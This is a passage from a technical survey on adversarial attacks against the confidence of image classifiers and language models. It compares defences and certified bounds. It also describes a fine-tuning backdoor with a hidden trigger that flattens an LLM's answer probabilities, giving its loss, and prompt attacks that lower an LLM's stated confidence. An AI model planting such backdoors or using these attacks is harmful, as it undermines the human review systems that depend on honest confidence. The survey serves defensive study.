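| CIFAR-10, Xu WideResNet | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.33 / 0.15 / 0.04 |
| ImageNet, Liu ConvNeXt-L | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.24 / 0.16 / 0.02 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.20 / 0.06 / −0.20 |

(Besides the swapped attack names noted earlier, the paper prints the formula for this signed gap with the wrong sign. The table uses the meanings given in the paper's text.)

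The results fit the prediction that adversarial training causes underconfidence. Without an attack, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 7 of the 8 ImageNet networks were underconfident. An overconfidence attack therefore often improved their calibration, as it did for Peng's network. But it made the four ImageNet ResNets overconfident by 12 to 28 points. The four newer ImageNet networks, two ConvNeXts and two Swin Transformers, stayed slightly underconfident.

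A narrow span doesn't make a network's confidence useful. Addepalli's ResNet-18 had the narrowest reliable span, but its confidence was 39 points below its accuracy before any attack. A network that gave every class the same probability on every image would have a span of zero.

Robust accuracy only roughly predicts the span. Peng's network had the highest robust accuracy of the 15, but Addepalli's, with robust accuracy almost 19 points lower, had a slightly narrower span. Xu's network had the widest span despite keeping 63.9 percent accuracy under label attacks. The mean can also hide large differences between images. In several CIFAR-10 networks, the underconfidence attack left some images with an entropy near 0.1 and pushed others to about 1.6.

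Ledda and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could make unfamiliar images look familiar. They mixed 800 images from CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen into the CIFAR-10 images, and used entropy to tell the two groups apart. For one WideResNet, an overconfidence attack on the unfamiliar images lowered the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.655. For Xu's network, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar images usually look more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images.

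These experiments include no network with ordinary training, so they can't show how much adversarial training narrows the span.

### The same attacks on ordinary and hardened networks

Emde and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They attacked an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. Their attacks generalise ACE, the one-step attack of Galil and El-Yaniv, and solve

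$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\eta\,L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,\omega\bigr)\quad\text{with the predicted label unchanged.}$$

The attacker chooses whether to raise the cross-entropy ($\eta=1$) or lower it ($\eta=-1$), and whether $\omega$ is the true label or the predicted one. Raising the loss on the predicted label is an underconfidence attack, and lowering it is an overconfidence attack. Raising the loss on the true label lowers confidence in correct predictions and tends to raise it in wrong ones, much like a maximum miscalibration attack. Lowering the loss on the true label usually does little harm.

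The table shows ECE in percent, computed with equal-count bins. The limits were 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hardened | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Raise loss on true label | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Lower loss on true label | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Raise loss on predicted label | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |
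| Lower loss on predicted label | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |

On ImageNet, the most damaging attack on each network raised ECE from 3.70 to 47.23 percent for the ordinary network and from 9.03 to 13.54 percent for the hardened one. These were different attacks, but the hardened network did better under every attack that seriously harmed the ordinary one. This is the clearest evidence that adversarial training can protect calibration.

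On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had an ECE of 20.69 percent without an attack, which was higher than the ordinary network's 18.79 percent under the worst attack. Adversarial training made ECE more stable on this dataset, but at a level few users would accept.

Even on ImageNet, hardening is worthwhile only if attacks are fairly common. It raised ECE by 5.3 points on clean images and lowered it by about 34 points under the worst attack. If ECE were a simple average over attacked and clean images, the hardened network would have the lower overall ECE once an attacker altered about one image in seven. Temperature scaling might remove much of the increase on clean images by raising the hardened network's confidence. But it would also raise confidence in wrong predictions, so overconfidence attacks would not need to raise it as much.

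The attack figures probably understate the worst case. The strongest attack on the ordinary ImageNet network produced a slightly lower ECE with a limit of 3/255 (46.92 percent) than with a limit of 2/255. A larger limit can't make the true worst case milder, so the search must have missed stronger attacks. The search stopped whenever the next step would have changed the label, and Emde and colleagues didn't check the results with a query-based search.

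### Defences compared on CIFAR-100

Obadinma and colleagues tested defences against the query-based maximum miscalibration attack, again with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | KS error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.497 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.279 |
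| Training on confidence attacks (CAAT) | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.440 |
| Misleading the search (AAA) | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.123 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.145 |

Adversarial training reduced the damage by less than a third and lowered accuracy by nine points. Obadinma and colleagues trained only on attacked images, with a perturbation limit of 0.1, twice that of the test attack. They used only 15 PGD steps per batch to preserve accuracy. Three WideResNets from RobustBench, which had much heavier training, had ECEs between 0.209 and 0.248 after the attack. But their ECEs were already between 0.137 and 0.190 before it, and their accuracy was only 62 to 69 percent.

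Calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT) replaces the label attack used in adversarial training with confidence attacks. For each batch, it creates an underconfident and an overconfident version of every image and adds the losses on the two versions. It reduced accuracy less than adversarial training did but gave less protection.

The choice of training attack may explain CAAT's weaker protection. CAAT uses the gradient-based confidence attack, which had raised the undefended network's ECE to only 0.187. The network therefore trains against much weaker attacks than the query-based search later used against it. Half of CAAT's images also add little to training, because an overconfidence attack on a correct prediction lowers the loss.

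Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) changes the network's output instead of its weights. It adjusts the logits slightly so that a query-based attacker following the output probabilities searches in the wrong direction. Accuracy stays the same because the top class does not change.

AAA therefore defends against one way of searching for images that lower the network's confidence, but those images still exist. An attacker who has the weights could find them by running the search on the original logits, and one who doesn't could build the attack on a similar network. Because AAA changes the logits only slightly, these images should also lower the confidence that users see.

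The next table shows ECE before and after the attack on other networks and data.

| Network and data | None | Adversarial training | CAAT | AAA | Compression scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.035 → 0.397 | 0.038 → 0.079 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.026 → 0.065 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 0.019 → 0.419 | 0.017 → 0.160 | 0.020 → 0.324 | 0.023 → 0.071 | 0.019 → 0.097 |
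| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.064 → 0.616 | 0.066 → 0.519 | 0.026 → 0.537 | 0.106 → 0.200 | 0.044 → 0.137 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.137 → 0.415 | 0.132 → 0.229 | 0.048 → 0.316 | 0.189 → 0.196 | 0.025 → 0.068 |

Adversarial training worked far better on Caltech-101 and the traffic signs than on CIFAR-100, and it gave more protection than CAAT in every case. Compression scaling had the lowest ECE after the attack in most cases, but its design makes that figure misleading.

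### What compression scaling assumes

Compression scaling maps the whole range of confidence into a narrow band at the top. Obadinma and colleagues divide confidence into 15 bins and usually use the top three or four as the new range. For each image, the method finds the temperature that produces the new confidence. With three bins, the new range is 0.8 to 1, and an even mapping would be

$$z_{\text{new}}=0.8+0.2\,z .$$

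A correct prediction that an attack has lowered to 0.5 then returns to 0.9.

The method assumes that low confidence is a sign of attack, because an accurate classifier is normally confident. But a network can also have low confidence on clean images that are hard to classify. If it gives a group of these images a confidence of 0.4 and classifies 40 percent of them correctly, it is calibrated on them. The mapping raises its confidence to 0.88, more than twice its accuracy on those images. Such images are rare in these datasets, where the networks are 88 to 98 percent accurate, so they barely affect the clean ECE. They would be more common in harder tasks or among images from a new source.

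Compression scaling can also stop a fixed confidence threshold from working. If a hospital sends every prediction with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor, none will be reviewed, because the mapped confidence never falls below 0.8. Obadinma and colleagues suggest reviewing a fixed share of the least confident predictions instead, because the mapping keeps predictions in the same order. However, the maximum miscalibration attack reverses much of that order, so the least confident predictions are mostly correct, and the mapping doesn't change this. The area under the risk-coverage curve depends only on the order, so it is the same with or without compression scaling.

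Obadinma and colleagues expect wrong predictions to stay near the bottom because raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it. Their results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 contradict this, since the overconfidence attack raised mean confidence to 0.996 with an average of 16 queries per image. A wrong prediction with confidence near 1 stays near 1 after the mapping.

Compression scaling keeps ECE low after the attack largely by limiting how far confidence can fall. If a network always reported a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, its ECE would stay at zero under any attack that left the predicted labels unchanged. Compression scaling moves confidences partway toward such a constant, which gives no information about which predictions are correct.

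The comparison used the same search against every defence, and no attack was designed around AAA or compression scaling. An attacker who knew about compression scaling could choose targets better. Because the lowest confidence is 0.8, lowering confidence in a correct prediction adds little to the ECE, so the attacker would concentrate on wrong predictions or on the order of the confidence scores. Obadinma and colleagues also chose the number of bins that gave the smallest error after the attack, which favours compression scaling against that attack.

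### Training that ties confidence to the perturbation

Several earlier methods changed the training target as well as the training images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, taught networks to become less confident as the change to an image grows. Their attack looks for a change that makes some wrong class as likely as possible. The target for the altered image blends the true label with a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes:

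$$t=\lambda\,t_{\text{true}}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Bigr)\right)^{\rho}.$$

With $\rho=10$ and ten classes, a change one tenth of the maximum size gives $\lambda=0.35$ and a target probability of 0.41 for the true class. At half the maximum size, the target is almost uniform across the classes. The aim is for the network to stay uncertain even on changes larger than those it saw in training, so that the system can reject attacked images by their low confidence.

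Training a network to lower its confidence on attacked images helps against an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer, but not against one who wants to overload human reviewers with low-confidence predictions, because lower confidence is what that attacker is trying to cause. An overconfidence attack on a wrong prediction is more like the attacks used in training, since both raise the probability of a wrong class.

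Tomani and Buettner (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, applied a calibration term to perturbed images. Obadinma and colleagues describe the term as directly minimising calibration error on adversarial examples. Of these methods, this one comes closest to a calibration term that takes attacks into account. Its main purpose, though, was to keep networks calibrated when the data change, as with a new camera or noisier images, which is an easier test than an attacker who searches for the worst change to each image.

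Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used attacks to decide how much to smooth each label. They found that networks are less calibrated on images that are easy to attack, and gave those images softer labels. The method uses attacks only to sort the training data, so it does not directly make the model's confidence harder for an attacker to change.

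More recent work has returned to examples that keep their label. For example, *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses low-confidence images that resemble the underconfident half of CAAT's training images.

### Certified bounds from randomised smoothing

Every defence above has been tested only against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could overturn the result. Certification instead proves that no change up to a given size can alter the prediction, or that none can move the confidence outside a given interval.

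Randomised smoothing can bound the damage from attacks on large networks. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and runs the network on every noisy copy. The smoothed classifier predicts the most common label, and its confidence is the average probability over the copies. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the averages can't change much.

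If the most common label appears with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$, the prediction can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p_A=0.9$, $p_B=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64.

A similar formula limits the smoothed confidence $z$. For any change of length at most $R$, it stays between

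$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z)-R/\sigma\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(z)+R/\sigma\bigr).$$

At $R=0.25$ and $z=0.9$, the interval is 0.61 to 0.99 with $\sigma=0.25$ and 0.78 to 0.96 with $\sigma=0.5$. More noise tightens the interval but makes the images harder to classify. When comparing training methods, Emde and colleagues mostly use a tighter version of this interval, based on the whole distribution of confidence over the noisy copies.

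The guarantee takes a lot of computation, and it is statistical because the true averages are unknown and have to be estimated from samples. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a failure probability of 0.001. The smoothed classifier abstains when the sample leaves too much doubt about the label.

Obadinma and colleagues tested smoothing on their ResNet-50s with 100 images from CIFAR-100. The certified lower limit on confidence did not differ dramatically between clean and attacked images, but certified accuracy was 74 percent on clean images and 59 percent on images from an underconfidence attack. The attack was made against the unsmoothed network and did not change that network's predicted labels, so smoothing partly turned an attack on confidence into a loss of accuracy.

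### From single predictions to calibration

Emde and colleagues combine the intervals for individual predictions into limits on the Brier score and on ECE. An operator can use these limits to see how badly calibrated the whole system could become, which the individual intervals don't show directly.

The certified Brier score puts these limits into the formula given earlier for the Brier score under attack, with the lower limit for correct predictions and the upper limit for wrong ones. Take three predictions:

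| Prediction | Confidence | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0.50 to 0.75 |

Without an attack, the Brier score is

$$\frac{(1-0.9)^2+(1-0.8)^2+0.6^2}{3}=0.137 .$$

In the worst case it is

$$\frac{(1-0.7)^2+(1-0.6)^2+0.75^2}{3}=0.271 .$$

Given the intervals, the calculation is exact because each prediction contributes separately to the Brier score, so an attacker gains nothing by coordinating changes to different images.

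Coordination matters for ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. The next table uses bins of width 0.2 for the same three predictions.

| Choice of confidences | Values | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.137 | 0.300 |
| Worst for the Brier score | 0.70, 0.60, 0.75 | 0.271 | 0.017 |
| Worst for ECE | 0.70, 0.60, just under 0.60 | 0.203 | 0.433 |

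The confidence values that maximise the Brier score put all three predictions in one bin, where their errors almost cancel. To maximise ECE, the attacker instead keeps the wrong prediction just below 0.60, in a separate bin. The certified Brier score therefore can't be used as a limit on ECE.

The certified calibration error is the highest ECE that the intervals allow. Finding it requires choosing a confidence and a bin for each prediction. Three predictions with two possible bins each give eight combinations, but thousands of predictions give too many to check. Emde and colleagues write the task as a mixed-integer program, in which the bin choices are zeros and ones and the confidences are continuous. They solve it with ADMM, an algorithm that relaxes the constraints and alternates between updating the two sets of variables. ADMM took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins.

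ADMM may miss the true maximum, so the result is only an approximate certificate. Gradient ascent on a smooth version of ECE gave values up to about 0.2 lower, which shows how much a weak solver can understate the worst case. The intervals can also include confidences that no real attack could produce, which raises the estimate. The estimate can therefore be above or below the real worst case, whereas the certified Brier score is a proven upper bound, apart from the sampling risk.

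The limits loosen as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 with $\sigma=1$ had an approximate certified ECE of 13 percent at radius 0.05, 38 percent at radius 1 and 81 percent at radius 3. Its certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct prediction that no attack within the radius can change, fell from 43 to 36 and then 22 percent. The calibration figures cover only images whose prediction passes certification, so they don't limit the calibration error on the rest.

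These radii are Euclidean and small compared with many of the attacks described earlier. The ImageNet attack above could change every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by 2/255. The Euclidean length of that change is 3.04, just beyond the largest radius that Emde and colleagues certified.

### Adversarial calibration training

Emde and colleagues also tried to improve the certificates through training. Adversarial calibration training (ACT) looks for image changes that worsen calibration, then trains the smoothed network to classify the altered images correctly. One version, Brier-ACT, searches for the changes that most increase the Brier score. The other, ACCE-ACT, uses the mixed-integer program to find changes that increase the calibration error of the whole batch.

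The method uses the calibration measure only to guide the attack. The training loss is still cross-entropy, with no added calibration term. ACCE-ACT used batches of 2,048 images because ECE is computed over a group of predictions. Its attack was only about 3 percent slower than the one in ordinary adversarial training of smoothed networks.

On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned adversarially trained networks for ten more epochs. The table gives the approximate certified ECE in percent, followed by the certified Brier score multiplied by 100. Each entry is the best result among networks within three points of the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

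| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.90 / 8.70 | 27.83 / 10.94 | 49.30 / 28.88 | 56.36 / 36.25 |
| Ten more epochs of the same | 9.99 / 8.09 | 27.15 / 10.12 | 42.72 / 20.86 | 51.71 / 31.89 |
| Brier-ACT | 9.97 / 8.10 | 27.07 / 10.20 | 41.32 / 19.38 | 52.13 / 32.54 |
| ACCE-ACT | 10.06 / 8.82 | 27.22 / 10.73 | 42.16 / 20.94 | 47.08 / 24.87 |

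At radius 1.0, ACCE-ACT lowered the certified error from 56.36 to 47.08 percent. Ten more epochs of ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 51.71 percent, so half of the gain came from the extra training. At radius 0.5, the extra training accounted for most or all of the gain. ACCE-ACT clearly improved on extra ordinary training only at radius 1.0.

Some networks that had received only adversarial training already had a lower certified error, but they were less accurate. One had a certified error of 44.96 percent at radius 1.0 and a certified accuracy of 26.9 percent. The networks in the table had certified accuracies of 35 to 38 percent, so the benefit of ACCE-ACT was that it lowered certified error without that loss of accuracy.

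ACCE-ACT also improved the certificates on CIFAR-100, SVHN and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. On ImageNet, the gains were only 1 to 2 percent.

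## What attacks do to language models' confidence

Language models face two kinds of attack on their confidence. An attacker who can fine-tune a model can plant a hidden trigger that flattens its answer probabilities. Altering the prompt can lower the model's verbal confidence, the figure it writes next to its answer. The main experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, most of which were not trained with a calibration objective.

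### A hidden condition in the weights

In the first kind of attack, the attacker fine-tunes a model and passes it on to others. The altered model behaves normally unless a question meets a hidden condition. It then picks the same answer as before but spreads its probability almost evenly over the options. A system that sends uncertain answers to a person for review would send these too, even though the unaltered model would have been confident in them.

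Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, tried this attack on four open models. They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets and tested it on a fifth. With the simplest condition, the attack succeeded on 97.2 percent of test questions for Yi-34B and on 100 percent for Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and the models kept their top answers.

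"Success" here means any rise in uncertainty. With six options, the maximum entropy is $\ln 6$, or 1.79, but a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as much as a rise from 0.10 to 1.79. A condition with no real effect could raise entropy on about half the questions by chance. Zeng and colleagues also used a second measure of uncertainty and reported the lower of the two success rates, which makes the figures somewhat more conservative.

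The attack transferred less well in Mistral-7B. Its success rate fell to 76.8 percent with a different prompt style and to 57.2 percent on biomedical questions, which is weak evidence of any effect. The other three models stayed at 100 percent with the new prompt style and had high rates on the biomedical questions.

### The attacker's loss is a confidence regulariser

The attacker's loss has the same form as label smoothing. It adds a penalty to cross-entropy, but only on the chosen questions:

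$$L=-\ln p_y+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the labelled answer and $u$ gives every option the same probability.

When both parts of the loss apply to the same question, the minimum is a smoothed label with $\alpha=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With six options, ordinary smoothing at $\alpha=0.1$ gives the labelled answer a target of 0.92. At $\alpha=0.9$ the target is 0.25, and each other option has 0.15. The labelled answer still has the highest target, so accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence is close to that of a guess.

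Tests on ordinary data are unlikely to reveal this if few questions meet the condition, and a calibration term can't correct it unless its training batches include such questions.

### Lowering verbal confidence through the prompt

In the second kind of attack, the attacker changes the question, the system prompt or the worked example that shows the model how to reply. The attacker only needs to be able to alter the prompt and read the model's answers.

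*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) mainly tests Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. It uses medical exam questions (MedMCQA), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). The models state their confidence in four ways: directly, after reasoning, step by step, and as an average over several responses.

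Two of the methods that altered the question lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 points on a 100-point scale. Confidence fell on 29 and 43 percent of the questions, and the drop on those questions was about 18 points. The methods also changed 22 and 42 percent of the answers that had been correct, and 35 and 74 percent of those that had been wrong. In smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, confidence dropped by 4 to 7 points on average.

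Obadinma and Zhu also added a fixed piece of text to the instructions for every question. The table compares random words, text that a search selected for lowering confidence, and a more natural-sounding version of that text. The figures are averages over the three datasets and four ways of stating confidence.

| Model and added text | Confidence lost (points) | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
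|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, random words | 0.3 | 45.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, selected text | 10.3 | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, natural-sounding text | 3.4 | 7.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5, random words | 0.8 | 5.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5, selected text | 1.6 | 6.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5, natural-sounding text | 6.7 | 6.5% | 25.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 30 percent, comes from one combination of dataset and prompting style, in which the selected text lowered Llama-3-8B's average confidence by 29.5 points. The published percentages for that run are consistent with the model having answered only 11 of 200 questions correctly before the attack. This is worse than guessing, so the experiment may have parsed many of the model's answers incorrectly.

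Verbal confidence is fairly hard to change, partly because it depends so little on the question. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions in order of importance, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even after most of the text was gone.

### When the answer changes too

The attacks on image classifiers described earlier left every predicted label unchanged, so accuracy stayed the same. Most of these prompt attacks can change the model's answers as well as its confidence, which affects both how much harm they do and how likely they are to be detected.

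Suppose a model gives a correct answer with 90 percent confidence. If an attack lowers its confidence to 70 percent without changing the answer, the model has become underconfident, and a person may review the case needlessly. If the attack also makes the answer wrong, 70 percent is far too high, and lowering it further would improve calibration. Average confidence falls by the same amount in both cases, but checking a sample of answers can reveal only the second failure, because the first leaves accuracy unchanged.

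Obadinma and Zhu found the largest changes in confidence on questions where the answer also changed. But they also tested versions of the attack aimed only at confidence, and concluded that the vulnerability doesn't depend strongly on changing answers. The GPT-3.5 results support this, since the natural-sounding text lowered confidence by 6.7 points but changed barely more correct answers than random words did.

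*PARROT* (2025) tests how models respond to users who press a false claim with apparent authority. It comes closer to a label-preserving attack because it separately reports the cases in which the answer stayed correct. In those cases, the pressure raised GPT-4's ECE by 0.076 and left GPT-4.1's almost unchanged, so vulnerability can differ a good deal between models from the same developer.

### Defences that fail or backfire

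Zeng and colleagues tried three defences against the hidden condition, all on Mistral-7B. The attack had succeeded on every question before any defence.

| Defence | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 2,000 other, unaltered questions | 100% |
| Removing words that look out of place in the input | 98% |
| Deleting the 20 percent of weights closest to zero | 76.8% |

The first result matters to developers who plan to calibrate a downloaded model. Calibration-aware fine-tuning also trains on ordinary questions with known answers, so developers can't assume it will remove a hidden condition. But the result comes from one model and one round of fine-tuning, which is too little evidence to show that it never would.

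Obadinma and Zhu tested defences on Llama-3-8B against the natural-sounding attack text. One paraphrased each prompt, and another, SmoothLLM, made random changes to it. Both altered the model's confidence even on unattacked prompts. Paraphrasing unattacked StrategyQA prompts, for example, raised average confidence by 24.8 points when the model stated its confidence directly.

Rewriting could also strengthen an attack. On the medical questions, again with directly stated confidence, the attack alone lowered average confidence by less than a point, but the attack and rewriting together lowered it by 34.5 points. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the successful attacks in most cases.

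These defences were designed for attacks that make a model produce forbidden text. Small changes in wording can break such an attack without affecting the reply to a harmless request. Verbal confidence is sensitive to wording whether or not the prompt contains an attack, so the same changes add noise to the confidence score the defence should protect.

### Newer models and models trained for calibration

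No one seems to have published an attack on the verbal confidence of models trained with scoring-rule rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a fine-tuning stage to five confidence-aware training methods and reports gains on 16 benchmarks that are robust across confidence formats, model architectures and applications. This kind of robustness is easier to achieve than resistance to someone who searches for a harmful prompt. In September 2026, *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues) still described research on manipulating apparent uncertainty as "a small body of work".

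The nearest evidence comes from typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the user supplies and write no text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. TypeSafe says it trained Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes that the reward is not public.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes an open reimplementation of this training. The model picks option $a$ with probability $p_a$ and earns $c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average training step then follows

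$$E\bigl[(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\ln p_a\bigr]=-\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2 ,$$

which is half the downward gradient of the Brier score. This makes the method a close relative of the scoring-rule rewards for verbal confidence.

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev and several open models by altering requests in ways meant to leave the right answer unchanged. The attacks changed 46.3 percent of Jev's correct decisions. When the researchers repeated the original requests, 0.17 percent of the answers were wrong.

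The comparison also includes two pairs of open models. The two versions of decider-2b differ only in a reinforcement learning stage that takes calibration into account. In the StartLux pair, the second version adds both reasoning and reinforcement learning. The last two columns cover decisions that were correct and had a confidence of at least 0.8 before the attack.

| Model | Correct decisions changed | Still at 0.8 or above after the attack | Wrong among those |
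|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 46.3% | 58.7% | 23.5% |
| decider-2b | 46.4% | 74.3% | 29.4% |
| decider-2b with reinforcement learning | 46.0% | 75.1% | 29.3% |
| StartLux | 39.4% | 70.7% | 25.3% |
| StartLux with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 69.1% | 29.8% |

The extra training did not measurably change decider-2b's vulnerability to the attacks. On the altered requests that were valid for both versions, the attacks changed 45.7 percent of each version's correct decisions, with a 95 percent interval for the difference of −0.5 to 0.6 points. A confidence threshold of 0.8 also let through about the same share of wrong decisions for both versions. StartLux became slightly more vulnerable, but its added reasoning may be the cause.

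Calibration training gave decider-2b no visible protection, just as DCA gave none to image classifiers. But this result comes from one small model, and it would look the same if the training had barely changed the model. The attacks were also developed against Jev and reused on the other models, so attacks designed for each version might have revealed a difference.

Hu and colleagues used language models to judge whether an altered request still had the same right answer. Those judgments matched another model's on only 65 to 75 percent of a small sample. Some of the changed decisions may therefore have been reasonable, though this should affect both versions of a model about equally.

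Attacks made the 0.8 confidence threshold fail in two ways for Jev. Without an attack, 99.4 percent of the confident, correct decisions stayed above the threshold when repeated, and none was wrong. Under attack, 41.3 percent fell below it and would have gone to a person, while 13.8 percent became wrong decisions that a service would have carried out automatically. Raising the threshold to 0.99 left 7.9 percent of the accepted decisions wrong, and the service could automate only 37.7 percent of cases.

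### What a developer can check

The developer should first check where the weights came from, because a model with a hidden condition can pass every test on ordinary data. This means finding out who trained the model and who fine-tuned it afterwards, and confirming that the files match the ones the publisher released. Small add-on weight files need the same checks, since Zeng and colleagues needed only a light form of fine-tuning. Once the model is in use, the developer can also look for a feature shared by the questions it answers correctly but with nearly flat probabilities.

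The second is how much confidence changes when someone rewords the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that rewording the request for confidence made verbal confidence less stable than rewording the request for an answer did, so a test should vary both. It should also repeat the original prompt several times, because *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) shows that verbal confidence varies even between responses that give the same answer. If 4 percent of answers change between identical prompts and 10 percent change between rewordings, rewording accounts for roughly 6 percentage points.

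Changes of answer and changes of confidence should be counted separately, for the reason given above. Accuracy can shift a great deal by itself. In *TypedBench* (2026), restating the same rule changed the strongest decision model's accuracy by 24 points.

Rewording prompts is more useful for testing a model before release than for estimating its confidence once it is in use. Biéchy and colleagues tested four reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and compared agreement across reworded prompts with agreement across repeated samples of the same prompt. Rewording gave significantly better calibration in 3 of 36 comparisons and significantly worse in another 3. Verbal confidence was not significantly better than repeated sampling in any comparison.

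The third check is whether separate confidence signals agree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measures both token probabilities and verbal confidence for every model, dataset and wording, and records how often the model writes a usable figure. Obadinma and Zhu found that attacks widened the gap between the two signals, so a large gap can be a warning. Higher uncertainty can also be a warning. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) found that token probabilities usually showed more uncertainty when an altered prompt led a model to a wrong answer than when the attack failed.

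The signals also disagree without an attack. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activations carry well-calibrated information about its accuracy, but in a direction almost unrelated to the one that determines its verbal confidence. A developer therefore has to measure the usual gap between the signals on unaltered questions before deciding how large a gap should trigger an alarm. For models that reason before answering, the probability of the answer token is nearly always close to 1, so agreement between several sampled answers is a better second signal.
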